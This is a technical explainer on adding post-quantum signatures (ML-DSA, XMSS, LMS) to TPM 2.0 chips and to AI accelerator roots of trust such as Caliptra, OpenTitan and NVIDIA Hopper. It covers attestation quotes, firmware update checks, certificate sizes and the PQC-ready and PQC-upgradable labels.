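Sending a 1 MB firmware file to the TPM for verification over the same I2C bus would take about 22 seconds, whereas sending the 64 bytes of an external mu takes under 2 milliseconds. Where a chip supports external mu, using it therefore saves time as well as getting around the limit on message length.

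### One quote with ML-DSA-87

A quote largely avoids the difficulty with signing commands because the TPM writes the message itself and can sign it whole. Software still uses TPM2_Quote.

Suppose a verifier needs PCRs 0, 4 and 7 from the SHA-384 bank, and the machine has an ML-DSA-87 attestation key whose name algorithm is SHA-384.

1. The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce and the list of registers.
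2. Software on the machine passes both to the TPM in a quote command. The command takes 73 bytes, the same as for an elliptic-curve key.
3. The TPM hashes the three register values together and writes a statement of 177 bytes. The statement starts with the four-byte tag and includes the key's qualified name, the nonce, clock and firmware details, the list of registers and the combined hash.
4. The TPM computes μ from the hash of its public key and the statement.
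5. It picks random masking values, derives a challenge from them and μ, and calculates a response using the private key. If the response might reveal something about the private key, the TPM discards it and tries again with new random values. ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts on average, so signing time varies from one quote to the next.
6. The TPM returns the statement and the signature, and the machine sends them to the verifier with the event log and the attestation key's certificate.
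7. The verifier checks the certificate, computes μ for itself and checks the signature. It then compares the nonce and replays the log in the same way as for any other quote.

Step 3 still needs a hash algorithm to combine the register values. In earlier versions of TPM 2.0, the chip used the one specified in the key's signature scheme. A pure ML-DSA key has no field for a hash algorithm in its scheme, so the TPM has to get it from somewhere else. The natural choice, and the one assumed here, is the key's name algorithm.

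The reply is where the difference in size appears:

| Part of the reply, in bytes | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, lengths and authorisation | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Statement | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| Signature with its identifiers and lengths | 104 | 3,313 | 4,631 |
| **Total** | **302** | **3,511** | **4,829** |
| Seconds over I2C at 400 kHz | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.109 |

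A chip with a 4,096-byte buffer could return the ML-DSA-65 quote but not the ML-DSA-87 one. This may be one reason TCG lets makers choose between them.

The quote's security also depends on the certificates behind it. If the authority that certified the attestation key signs with ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge a certificate for their own key without breaking the TPM's signature. The authority, the verifier and any intermediate certificate issuers therefore also have to adopt post-quantum signatures.

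### Hash-based and hybrid signatures

The security of ML-DSA and ML-KEM depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If cryptographers found a serious weakness in lattice schemes, as they did in SHA-1, both post-quantum algorithms that profile 1.07 requires could become insecure at the same time.

Hash-based signatures would be the natural backup because they depend only on a hash function. Two of them, LMS and XMSS, already have numbers in the Trusted Computing Group's registry. But neither is among the post-quantum algorithms that version 185 added, and the profile's table doesn't list them, so they are optional at most.

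LMS and XMSS are awkward for a general-purpose signing chip because each key can make only a fixed number of signatures, and the signer has to record which parts of the key it has used. Using a part twice can let an attacker forge signatures. SLH-DSA, the third hash-based scheme that NIST has standardised, doesn't have this problem, but its shortest signature takes 7,856 bytes. Together with headers and a quote's statement, the signature nearly fills even an 8,192-byte buffer. Generating an SLH-DSA key also takes much more computation than generating an ML-DSA key, as IETF's *Adapting Constrained Devices for PQC* (2026) explains, so storing only a seed would save less than it does for ML-DSA.

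Version 185 also has no identifier for a hybrid signature, which combines a conventional and a post-quantum signature so that an attacker has to break both. An operator can get much the same effect with two attestation keys. The verifier sends one nonce, requests a quote under an ECDSA key and another under an ML-DSA key, and accepts the machine only if both quotes are valid and report the same PCR values. The verifier must also confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM, because otherwise a compromised machine could forward one of the quotes from a healthy machine. An authority can establish this from the conventional and ML-KEM endorsement certificates if it can link both certificates to one chip.

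Profile 1.07 adds post-quantum signatures but keeps RSA and elliptic curves, so software can still choose which key the TPM uses to sign a quote. Once quantum computers can break ECDSA, an attacker could forge quotes that fool a verifier that accepts ECDSA alone, even if the machine supports ML-DSA. A verifier that accepts the SHA-1 bank is already vulnerable in a similar way, because an attacker can make two different boot loaders with the same SHA-1 hash.

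## Which TPM chips can run or be upgraded to post-quantum signatures

By late 2026, at least two discrete TPMs could sign with a form of ML-DSA. One was a pre-production part, and the other was known from a demonstration. Version 185 did not change existing TPMs, so an older TPM 2.0 can gain the algorithm only if its hardware has room for it and its maker writes new firmware.

### From emulators to working firmware

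Researchers began testing lattice schemes in TPMs years before NIST finished its standards. FutureTPM, an EU research project, added several, including Kyber and Dilithium, to IBM's software TPM, a program that imitates the chip. NIST later turned those two schemes into ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The project ran the program on a laptop-class processor and concluded that the two schemes could do most of what RSA and elliptic curves do in a TPM, though they typically needed about ten times as much memory.

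Fiolhais and Sousa (2023), in *QR TPM in Programmable Low-Power Devices*, moved this emulator to two slower processors, an ARM Cortex-A7 at 900 MHz and a RISC-V U74 at 1.2 GHz. They used no vector instructions, because TPMs have no vector unit. These are their median times over 100 runs, in seconds:

| Processor and operation | RSA-2048 | ECC P-256 | Dilithium III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A7, create a key | 3.54 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
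| Cortex-A7, sign | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| Cortex-A7, verify | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| U74, create a key | 4.00 | 3.28 | 3.51 |
| U74, sign | 3.22 | 3.17 | 2.98 |
| U74, verify | 3.23 | 3.75 | 3.13 |

Fiolhais and Sousa concluded that Dilithium was on par with RSA and elliptic curves, but their figures are weak evidence for that. Checking an RSA signature normally takes a small fraction of the time needed to make one. In their tests the two took almost equally long, so most of the measured time must have gone into something other than cryptography. They had compiled the emulator without optimisation, and every command passed through a network socket between two programs.

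A later measurement is consistent with this. Ishikiriyama's *wolfTPM Firmware TPM* (2026) reports that wolfSSL's cryptographic library made 1.5 ML-DSA-44 signatures a second on a simple 80 MHz processor core. ML-DSA-44 is smaller than Dilithium III, but that core runs at less than a tenth of the Cortex-A7's clock speed.

Fiolhais and Sousa also argued that makers could add the new algorithms to TPMs already in use. They never ran the code on a physical TPM, so their experiment didn't test this, but it did show that the programming is manageable. They changed 880 lines of the emulated TPM to add another lattice protocol, which lets a receiver pick one of several messages without the sender learning which one.

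A chip maker that had used the 2023 prototype's code would have had to replace it. The prototype signed a precomputed hash with the ordinary signing command, which doesn't work for pure ML-DSA, and NIST changed details of Dilithium before standardizing it as ML-DSA. wolfSSL's firmware TPM, by contrast, has the key types and commands from version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification.

### What an older chip needs

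Algorithm identifiers give software a way to request ML-DSA. To carry out the request, a chip also needs the following.

**Program space.** wolfSSL built its firmware TPM for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures, and Ishikiriyama lists the size of several builds:

| Public-key algorithms | Code | Total memory, including code |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | 183 KB | About 430 KB |
| RSA and ECC | 217 KB | About 480 KB |
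| ECC, ML-DSA and ML-KEM | 229 KB | About 510 KB |
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM | 170 KB | About 450 KB |

Adding the two post-quantum algorithms to the ECC build adds 46 KB of code and raises total memory use by about 80 KB. Profile 1.07 also requires RSA. Judging by the first two rows, that could add as much as 50 KB and push the total past the 512 KB available in this design. Other makers' code will differ in size, but a discrete TPM already on a motherboard can't get more memory.

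**Working memory.** ML-DSA-87 uses a matrix with eight rows and seven columns, in which every entry is a polynomial with 256 coefficients. At four bytes per coefficient, the matrix takes

`8 × 7 × 256 × 4 = 57,344 bytes`

A small chip can avoid storing it by computing each entry from a 32-byte seed when needed. It must then repeat that work for each of the roughly four attempts a signature takes, so signing uses less memory but takes longer.

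TPMs normally have a coprocessor for the very large numbers used in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Lattice schemes such as ML-DSA instead need many multiplications of small numbers, and Fiolhais and Sousa expected future TPMs to include a vector engine for them. An older chip would probably have to do most of this work on its main core. In wolfSSL's software-only test on an 80 MHz core, ML-DSA-44 verified signatures about 14 times as fast as ECDSA, but that ratio doesn't apply to a chip with a coprocessor for ECDSA and none for ML-DSA.

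**Protection against side channels.** Someone with physical access can record a chip's power consumption while it signs and try to work out the private key. The usual defence, masking, splits each secret value into random parts and computes on them separately, which takes more time and memory. Fiolhais and Sousa listed side-channel security among the remaining challenges. Makers have since made progress on related chips. Power Systems Design's *Infineon’s PQC-Certified Contactless and Dual-Interface Security Controller* (2025) describes Infineon's SLC27 controller, which isn't a TPM but has an ML-KEM and ML-DSA library with a Common Criteria certificate.

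**Larger buffers.** An ML-DSA-87 signature doesn't fit into the common 4,096-byte command buffer.

**A safe way to install the new firmware.** The draft of profile 1.07 requires every PC TPM to support firmware updates, but it doesn't specify a signature algorithm, and the Trusted Computing Group lets the manufacturer choose the update method. An update signed with ECDSA is still safe in 2026 and could install a quantum-safe check for later updates, as long as no permanent code in the chip continues to accept updates signed only with ECDSA. Like an update signed with RSA, it has to be installed before attackers can forge updates of their own.

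### Infineon's hash-signed updates

Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) announced the SLB 9672 in February 2022 as the first TPM with a post-quantum check on its firmware updates. Customers could order it immediately. The check uses XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme. XMSS limits the number of signatures per key, but this hardly matters for firmware because only the manufacturer signs updates, and it does so rarely.

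An XMSS key consists of many one-time keys. The signer hashes their public halves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one 32-byte value is left. That value and a 32-byte seed make up the public key. A signature uses one of the one-time keys and includes the hashes needed to connect it to the final value. With 1,024 one-time keys, ten levels of hashes are needed, and the signature has this length:

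`4 (key number) + 32 (random value) + 67 × 32 (one-time signature) + 10 × 32 (path) = 2,500 bytes`

Schläffer (2023), in *Firmware integrity in the quantum age*, gives 2.5 kB as the size of the signature on an SLB 9672 update, which matches this variant. One update a month would use up 1,024 signatures in 85 years. An update works like this:

1. Infineon's update authority writes a manifest for the new firmware and signs it with both XMSS and ECDSA. The XMSS private key is on a cryptographic token, together with a counter that shows which one-time keys it has used.
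2. The owner sends the manifest, the signatures and the protected firmware to the TPM.
3. The TPM checks the XMSS signature with the 64-byte public key that it already holds, and accepts or rejects the firmware accordingly.

The maker handles the slow parts of XMSS, which are generating keys and signing. Schläffer estimates that on a 100 MHz processor, generating an XMSS key takes 149 seconds, signing takes 0.69 seconds and verifying takes 0.14 seconds. The maker's main difficulty is maintaining the counter that tracks used one-time keys, because restoring an old backup of the token could lead to reusing one. The ECDSA signature remains as a second check, so a weakness in one scheme alone shouldn't be enough to forge an update.

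This protects the chip's firmware against a quantum attacker, but not the keys the chip uses for its owner. Infineon's *SLB 9672 TPM 2.0* (2024) lists RSA and elliptic curves as the chip's public-key algorithms. According to the *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB 9672 TPM2.0 Data Sheet*, the chip comes with three endorsement keys and their certificates, for RSA-2048, P-256 and P-384. A quantum attacker could therefore still forge quotes without touching the firmware.

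Infineon's marketing blurs this difference. In June 2026 the company announced that the SLB 9672 would work with Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, and called the chip a "quantum-resilient root of trust". In the same press release, reproduced in The Quantum Insider's *Infineon Advances Post-Quantum Security for Robotics Applications* (2026), Infineon listed ML-KEM and ML-DSA as features of its next generation of TPMs. It promised customers of the current generation an easy transition but did not say whether that means new firmware or a new chip.

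Post-quantum support matters because these chips will be in use for a long time. Infineon committed in 2022 to keep the SLB 9672 available for at least ten years. In his slides, Schläffer gives an average device lifetime of 15 years and expects quantum computers to be able to break current cryptography by 2035. A device built in 2032 could therefore still be using an SLB 9672 in 2047. Schläffer also notes that a chip's cryptography can be updated after it ships only if the hardware can support the new algorithms.

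### PQC-ready and PQC-upgradable

On 24 August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) defined two labels to help buyers judge such claims. A TPM is "PQC-ready" if it meets all of profile 1.07. It is "PQC-upgradable" if it doesn't meet the profile yet but can be updated in the field to do so, using an update process that is itself quantum-safe.

To earn the first label, a chip therefore needs ML-KEM as well as ML-DSA, along with the required conventional algorithms, the new commands and the minimum amounts of memory, and it must not support SHA-1. Optional algorithms don't affect whether it qualifies. Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) encourages companies to ask vendors for clear evidence and to avoid TPMs that advertise compliance without providing the full set of capabilities.

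The label also covers only the TPM. For example, a PC with a PQC-ready chip may still check its own firmware with an RSA signature.

"PQC-upgradable" is the harder claim to check. TCG's definition requires a chip to be capable of a secure upgrade, but doesn't require the maker to have finished the firmware or promised a date. The SLB 9672's XMSS check meets the condition on the update process, and Infineon advertises an option to update the chip's algorithms. But Infineon's plan to put ML-DSA into a new generation suggests that the SLB 9672's hardware can't meet the rest of profile 1.07, or that Infineon doesn't think the upgrade is worthwhile. A buyer who needs quotes with post-quantum signatures should ask for the upgrade itself, or for a contract that commits the maker to one.

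Software can read the profile version that a TPM reports. For version 1.07, the draft sets this value to 00000107 in hexadecimal. The value is useful for taking inventory of a fleet, but it is only the maker's claim that the chip meets the profile.

Chip makers couldn't get independent certification when TCG introduced the labels. TCG was updating its certification programme for profile 1.07 and said it would announce when makers could apply. It had published its latest protection profile for laboratory evaluations in December 2025, three months before version 185 of the library. Upgraded chips face a further delay because security certificates normally apply to particular firmware versions. A maker may have to get a chip evaluated again after adding ML-DSA, and some customers can't install the new firmware until then.

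### A certificate for the new endorsement key

An upgraded TPM can derive an ML-KEM endorsement key from its factory seed, but the key proves nothing until the maker certifies it.

Before selling a chip, a maker that knows the chip's seed can compute the key that future firmware will derive, certify that key and hold the certificate back. The draft profile allows makers to release post-quantum endorsement certificates through a field upgrade. The endorsement certificate then has an extra attribute, TCGPQCVersion, which specifies the firmware version needed to make the post-quantum certificates available. This attribute presumably belongs in the conventional certificate, since a verifier can read that one before the upgrade.

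This attribute lets a verifier distinguish a chip that needs an update from one that will never have a post-quantum identity. But the maker must have planned ahead, because the later firmware has to derive exactly the key in the certificate. Makers could hardly have been sure it would before TCG settled how TPMs use ML-KEM.

For chips sold earlier, the maker has to certify the new key after the upgrade. There are at least two ways for the chip to prove its identity:

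| Proof of identity | Safe against a quantum attacker? |
|---|---|
| An encrypted challenge to the old RSA or elliptic-curve endorsement key | No |
| A secret that the maker installed at the factory, used with symmetric cryptography | Yes, if only trusted firmware can use the secret |

The old endorsement key is secure enough for this as long as quantum computers can't break it. Once they can, an attacker could compute its private half, answer the challenge and get a certificate for an ML-KEM key that isn't in a TPM. Owners who rely on this method therefore have a deadline for getting the certificate as well as for installing the firmware. The maker has to run a certification service for chips it may have sold ten years earlier.

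A company that attests only its own machines can certify the new keys itself while it still trusts the old ones, without waiting for the TPM's maker. It can then set its verifiers to accept those certificates, though outsiders would have no particular reason to trust them.

Verifiers may also need to know which firmware a TPM is currently running. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware*, an authority could record the firmware version in the attestation key's certificate. Version 1.83 of the library also introduced "firmware-limited" key hierarchies, whose keys depend on the firmware the chip is running. Malicious firmware can report a false version number, but it can't use keys that belong to the genuine version. Profile 1.07 doesn't require these hierarchies, so a verifier can't assume that a PC has them.

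The new certificates are also large, and an older chip may not have room for them. The draft only recommends that software be able to read the certificates from the TPM, so a maker could publish them online instead.

### Products in late 2026

Most public information about the new chips comes from wolfSSL, which sells software for them and worked with both manufacturers. It is good evidence that the hardware exists and runs, but less useful for learning when customers can buy the chips.

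| TPM | Type | Post-quantum functions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon SLB 9672 | Discrete | XMSS check on its own updates | On sale since 2022 |
| Infineon SLB 9678 | Discrete | Hash-ML-DSA and ML-DSA signing | Demonstrated in autumn 2026 |
| SEALSQ QVault | Discrete | ML-DSA, Hash-ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Pre-production in August 2026 |
| NVIDIA's TPM for Jetson Orin | Firmware | No ML-DSA or ML-KEM | Shipping |
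| wolfSSL's TPM for Jetson Orin | Firmware | ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Early preview in November 2026 |

*wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) described the **QVault**, from the Swiss chip company SEALSQ, as being in "public pre-production" on 26 August. The chip supports all three versions of ML-DSA and all three of ML-KEM, so verifiers and buyers wouldn't be limited by the maker's choice. It still wasn't shipping a week later, when a joint press release from SEALSQ and wolfSSL, *SEALSQ Announces wolfTPM Support for Its Post-Quantum TPM Technology* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), described it as "on track to be the first shipping" TPM with the new algorithms in silicon. The release reports that physical chips passed all of wolfSSL's post-quantum tests, including ML-DSA signing and ML-KEM decapsulation at every strength.

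wolfSSL designed those tests for the algorithms and commands in version 185 of the library, which are only part of profile 1.07. The results make the QVault a strong candidate for the PQC-ready label without settling whether it qualifies.

The **Infineon SLB 9678** appears to be the next generation that Infineon announced in June. *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) reports a demonstration in Mountain View, California, with the chip connected to an Infineon microcontroller over I2C. The TPM made Hash-ML-DSA signatures, rejected an altered signature, sealed a secret to PCR values, and supplied its endorsement certificates.

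The demonstration also included a TLS connection in which the TPM signed with ML-DSA and the microcontroller handled ML-KEM. It therefore didn't show the TPM using ML-KEM, which a post-quantum endorsement key requires. The TLS signature is the result more relevant to the PQC-ready label, because Hash-ML-DSA is optional in profile 1.07. Ishikiriyama gives the firmware version, 45.91, but no sales date.

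**Firmware TPMs.** A firmware TPM runs on the main processor, which is faster and has much more memory than a separate TPM chip, so ML-DSA is much easier to run. *Bringing Post-Quantum TPM 2.0 to the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfTPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) compares two firmware TPMs on the same Jetson Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded devices. NVIDIA's firmware TPM follows version 1.62 of the TPM 2.0 library specification, so it can't offer ML-DSA until NVIDIA supplies new firmware. wolfSSL's firmware TPM made 914 ML-DSA-65 signatures a second. It had 512 KB of working memory for its data, out of about 47 MB available in the processor's protected mode.

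However, the new TPM couldn't yet replace the old one. It was a preview that loaded from the Linux file system after the machine had started, so it had no record of the boot to sign. wolfSSL's next goal was to build it into the protected system software so it would start early enough to take boot measurements. The speed also comes with the usual weakness of firmware TPMs, which share a chip with the operating system they report on. Ishikiriyama still recommends a discrete TPM where physical tampering is a concern.

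Updating a firmware TPM depends on the signature that protects the processor's firmware. An attacker who can forge that signature can replace the TPM and everything else the signature protects, however strong the TPM's algorithms are.

**Virtual TPMs.** A cloud provider can add ML-DSA to a virtual TPM by updating its software, without changing any chip on the customer's side. If the provider runs its own certificate authority, it can also certify the new endorsement keys itself. The verifier has to trust the provider's certificates and the physical server under the hypervisor. The certificates also need post-quantum signatures. If an older discrete TPM attests to that server's boot, its quotes still depend on RSA or elliptic curves.

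## What the TPM record suggests for AI accelerator roots of trust

The GPUs and similar accelerators that train and run large AI models have their own roots of trust, which do much the same jobs as a TPM. Like the TPM's designers, the designers of these roots of trust have to commit to algorithms before anyone knows how long those algorithms will stay secure.

Remote parties depend on these reports because they can't inspect the chips. A hospital that rents accelerators in another company's data centre can check, before it sends patient records, that the chips are genuine and that nobody has opened their debug ports. Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip* explains that confidential computing, which protects data from the operator of the machine, requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy. Governments could use the same mechanism to verify agreements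 on AI. If accelerators attest to their firmware, inspectors have some reason to believe the chips' records of how much computing a company has done. But the operator may then have a motive to cheat, as well as physical access to the chips and plenty of time. Inspectors may also read the chips' records years later, so the signatures must stay unforgeable for as long as the records matter, whereas the hospital needs that protection only while it connects.

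### A root of trust inside the accelerator

A discrete TPM communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard, and an attacker can put a small device between the two. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, warns that reasonably skilled attackers can get around a separate security chip this way. An accelerator's root of trust is a small block on the same piece of silicon (the die) as the processor, where the wires are much harder for an attacker to reach.

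A TPM only records what other components load, but an on-die root of trust checks the signature on its own firmware before running it. It is among the first parts of the chip to start, and the code that checks the signature is in boot ROM, which nobody can change after production. To accept only the maker's signature, this code compares the maker's public keys with a hash stored in the chip's fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

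A TPM's attestation key normally stays the same when the machine's firmware changes, and the TPM reports the firmware's hashes separately. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), another TCG design, makes the keys themselves depend on the firmware. Caliptra does it in four steps:

1. The hardware decrypts a random secret that the maker put into the fuses. The ROM derives the factory identity key, called IDevID, from it.
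2. The ROM mixes in random bits that the owner may have added to the fuses and derives the owner's identity key, LDevID. The factory key signs a certificate for it.
3. The ROM hashes the first piece of firmware, mixes the hash and the chip's debug state into the secret, and derives a key for that firmware.
4. The first firmware does the same for the runtime firmware. It passes on the new secret and withholds its own.

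In simplified form, each firmware step is

`secret_new = HMAC(secret_old, H(next firmware) ‖ other settings)`

Each layer signs a certificate for the next layer's key and includes the measurement in it. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key and a certificate with the wrong hash. An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware can't reverse the HMAC to recover the identity keys.

### How a verifier and an accelerator agree on algorithms

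A verifier collects this evidence through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol from the industry group DMTF. The exchange resembles the start of a TLS connection:

1. The verifier and the accelerator settle which version of SPDM to use and what each can do.
2. The verifier sends the signature and hash algorithms it accepts, with one bit for each, and the accelerator picks from them.
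3. The verifier fetches the certificate chain.
4. It sends a nonce and asks for signed measurements.

SPDM specifies the hash algorithm once per session, whereas TPM 2.0 puts an identifier next to each digest that needs one. Anyone who archives SPDM measurements for later inspection also has to archive the negotiation, or it will be unclear which algorithm produced the digests.

An attacker on the connection could delete the stronger algorithms from the verifier's list. Since version 1.2, the signature on the measurements also covers the negotiation messages, so the verifier notices the change. But an attacker who can forge signatures under the weaker algorithm can also sign a false record of the negotiation. The verifier itself therefore has to refuse the old algorithm, as with a TPM's SHA-1 bank.

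In 2025, DMTF added ML-DSA to SPDM in version 1.4. This caused less trouble than it did in the TPM, where the signing command took a digest but ML-DSA needed the message itself. An SPDM signer hashes the whole exchange, adds a fixed 100-byte prefix before the hash, and signs the result. With SHA-384, the signed message is always 148 bytes, short enough for any signing engine to take whole.

In the Caliptra 1.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as a signing service for an SPDM program elsewhere on the chip, so Caliptra doesn't run SPDM by itself.

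### Caliptra's two generations

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA created Caliptra as a block that chip designers can copy into their own processors. CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group, maintains it. According to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, Google was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with its suppliers to add it to their chips, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware design for version 2.1 in October 2025.

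A line-by-line comparison of the ROM specifications for 1.0 and 2.0, in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation, makes it possible to see what post-quantum signatures cost the design:

| | Caliptra 1.0 | Caliptra 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on its firmware | ECDSA P-384, and LMS if a fuse requires it | ECDSA P-384, and either LMS or ML-DSA-87 |
| Identity and attestation keys | ECDSA P-384 | ECDSA P-384 and ML-DSA-87 |
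| Hash for boot measurements | SHA-384 | SHA-384 |
| Device secret in fuses | 384 bits | 512 bits |
| Keys and signatures at the start of a firmware file | 5,520 bytes | 16,588 bytes |

(The last row adds up the fields of the unsigned preamble in each version.)

The designers changed the marker at the start of every firmware file, added a field for the key type, and replaced the full list of the maker's keys with a list of hashes. A Caliptra 1.0 ROM can't read files in the new format, so an accelerator that has one keeps ECDSA attestation for life, for much the same reason that most TPM 1.2 chips kept SHA-1.

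In one place, version 1.0 left enough spare room for a later algorithm. It reserved 768 bits of fuses for details of the factory certificate and used 352. The second generation needed a separate key identifier for ML-DSA, which enlarged the record to 512 bits.

What an owner or maker can change later depends on where each piece of the design is:

| Place | Contents in Caliptra 2.x | Change after manufacture |
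|---|---|---|
| ROM | Signature checks, derivation of the identity keys | None |
| Fuses that the maker sets | Device secret, hash of the maker's key list | None |
| Fuses that stay open | Revoked keys, oldest firmware allowed, LMS or ML-DSA, owner's random bits | Each bit once |
| Firmware | Attestation commands and other cryptographic services | Any update with valid signatures |

The choice between LMS and ML-DSA is more limited than the table suggests, because the hash of the maker's key list covers either LMS keys or ML-DSA keys. The maker in effect chooses when it burns that hash, unless the surrounding chip can supply another one.

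Firmware could in principle add a new signature algorithm for the last key in the chain, which signs measurements. But the certificates above that key come from the ROM and the factory, and an attacker who can forge any of them can insert a false key below it.

### OpenTitan and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and partners started in 2019, shows another set of choices. Machine Herald (2026), summarising a Google announcement, reports that it now ships in two Dell Chromebooks on a Nuvoton chip, and that Google planned to install it in its data centres later in 2026. OpenTitan is a general root of trust from outside the accelerator business, but its designers had to answer the same questions.

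OpenTitan's ROM checks the next stage of firmware with ECDSA on the P-256 curve. A setting in one-time programmable memory can make it also require a signature in SPHINCS+, the hash-based scheme that NIST standardised as SLH-DSA. The device certificates use only ECDSA. With the second check on, a quantum attacker could therefore forge attestation reports but not firmware. The same is true of the Infineon TPM that uses hash-based signatures for its firmware updates.

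NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, announced in 2022, use one fixed suite of algorithms for attestation. NVIDIA burns a P-384 private key into each chip's fuses and certifies the matching public key. When a verifier sends an SPDM measurement request with a 32-byte nonce, the GPU returns a report with an ECDSA signature over a SHA-384 hash. NVIDIA's open-source verifier expects a 96-byte signature and a chain of five certificates from any Hopper GPU. It selects the algorithms by GPU generation, so the report doesn't have to name them. An attacker with a quantum computer that could derive a GPU's private key from its public key could pass off any machine as that GPU.

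AMD and NVIDIA both work on Caliptra, but that doesn't establish which of their accelerators contain it, or in which version. A buyer has to ask about the particular chip, because whether the chip can ever have a post-quantum identity depends on whether it contains Caliptra 1.x or 2.x.

### Putting the TPM's questions to the new designs

Caliptra's certificates name their algorithms, as all X.509 certificates do, and its firmware files identify theirs with a type byte. Its 32 measurement registers, also called PCRs, have no algorithm identifier. Each is 384 bits long and works only with SHA-384, as TPM 1.2's registers worked only with SHA-1.

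The designers rely instead on a margin of safety. Finding a SHA-384 collision by brute force takes about 2¹⁹² attempts, compared with 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, the hash TCG's predecessors chose. An attack that improved on brute force as much as the best SHA-1 attacks did would still be far from practical against SHA-384. A fixed hash with this much margin is a reasonable bet for a chip with a working life of ten years.

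Caliptra's documents give conflicting values even for the identifiers it has. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation, the ROM specification for 2.1 uses a type byte of 1 for ECDSA with ML-DSA and 3 for ECDSA with LMS. The main specification uses 1 for ECDSA with LMS and 2 for ECDSA with ML-DSA. A signing tool written from the main specification would therefore mislabel its files. TCG avoids this problem by keeping its numbers in one registry.

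The design still lets the maker use SHA-1 to compute the key identifier in the factory certificate, although the threat model assumes that SHA-1 provides no security. This does no harm, since software uses the identifier only to find the right certificate and then checks the signature.

**Room for larger keys and signatures.** Caliptra 2.x sizes its firmware fields for the largest scheme it supports. A file that uses LMS contains 11,104 bytes of padding, because its 48-byte keys and 1,620-byte signatures sit in fields of 2,592 and 4,628 bytes. An SLH-DSA signature, at 7,856 bytes or more, wouldn't fit. *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, 2026) notes that Falcon, which NIST has not finished standardising, has shorter keys and signatures than ML-DSA. Falcon would fit into the fields, but Caliptra still couldn't use it because the ROM has no code to verify its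 signatures.

Certificates grow more than anything else. Caliptra's chain has at least six, and the keys and signatures in six ML-DSA-87 certificates come to

`6 × (2,592 + 4,627) = 43,314 bytes`

With P-384, the same six certificates contain 1,152 bytes of keys and signatures. SPDM versions before 1.4 use a 16-bit number for the length of a certificate chain, which limits the chain to 65,535 bytes. Eight or nine ML-DSA-87 certificates, including their other fields, would reach that limit, and a manufacturer with several certificate authorities above the factory key could have a chain that long.

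A data centre can easily handle the traffic. Collecting 43 KB from each of 100,000 accelerators comes to about 4.3 GB, and a verifier can cache the certificates that don't change.

Timing needs more care because some ML-DSA-87 signatures take much longer than others. Reddy puts the chance that any one signing attempt succeeds at 25.6%, so a signature takes about four attempts on average. If a verifier asks 100,000 accelerators for one signature each, nearly 900 of them will need more than 16 attempts. A verifier that based its timeout on the average would report healthy chips as faulty.

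Caliptra's ROM can store only eight measurements before its runtime firmware loads. If the chip sends more, attestation has to stay off until the next cold restart. This is a nuisance for the operator, but it is the right way to fail because it avoids reports that look valid but prove nothing, like those produced when PC firmware left a TPM bank empty.

Caliptra's firmware signatures cover only a short header, which contains a hash of a table that holds the hashes of the firmware images. The maker hashes the header with SHA-384 for ECDSA and LMS or with SHA-512 for ML-DSA, so ML-DSA always receives a 64-byte digest of the header. This keeps the hardware simple but gives up ML-DSA's built-in protection against collisions, which is a small loss with SHA-512.

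Caliptra 2.x accepts a firmware update only if it has two valid signatures, one from ECDSA and one from LMS or ML-DSA. The owner can add its own signatures and require those too. A quantum attacker who can forge only ECDSA signatures therefore can't get malicious firmware accepted. Caliptra 1.0 offers the same protection with LMS if the maker or owner has set the fuse for it, and otherwise relies on ECDSA alone.

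The limit on how many times an LMS key can sign matters as little here as the XMSS limit does for Infineon's updates. Each of the maker's 32 LMS keys can sign 32,768 (2¹⁵) times, enough for one release a week for 630 years.

**New identities.** CHIPS Alliance is frank that the factory identity can't be renewed. An attacker who copies the device secret in the supply chain can impersonate the chip for good. As a remedy, the owner can burn fresh random bits into the fuses when the chip arrives, which gives it a new LDevID that the attacker can't derive:

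1. The owner connects the new accelerator in a controlled setting and tells it to program the bits.
2. After a restart, the chip derives the new identity and certifies it with the factory key.
3. The owner records the new identity, or certifies it with a certificate authority of its own.
4. From then on, the owner rejects any other LDevID for that chip, even if the factory key has signed it.

There are two slots for such bits, so an owner can do this at most twice, and a later buyer may find both slots used. The procedure protects only against a stolen secret. It doesn't change the algorithm, because the ROM determines which kinds of key the chip derives. A Caliptra 1.0 chip therefore gets another ECDSA identity, which a quantum attacker could break like the first.

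A 2.x chip derives both an ECDSA identity and an ML-DSA identity from the same secret from the start, so its maker doesn't have to predict what later firmware will derive, which was the hard part of certifying post-quantum keys for older TPMs. The main specification for 2.1 requires both kinds of signature on each certificate, but its detailed certificate tables still list only ECDSA. In October 2026, CHIPS Alliance listed certificate refresh among the Caliptra topics at the Open Compute Project's annual summit.

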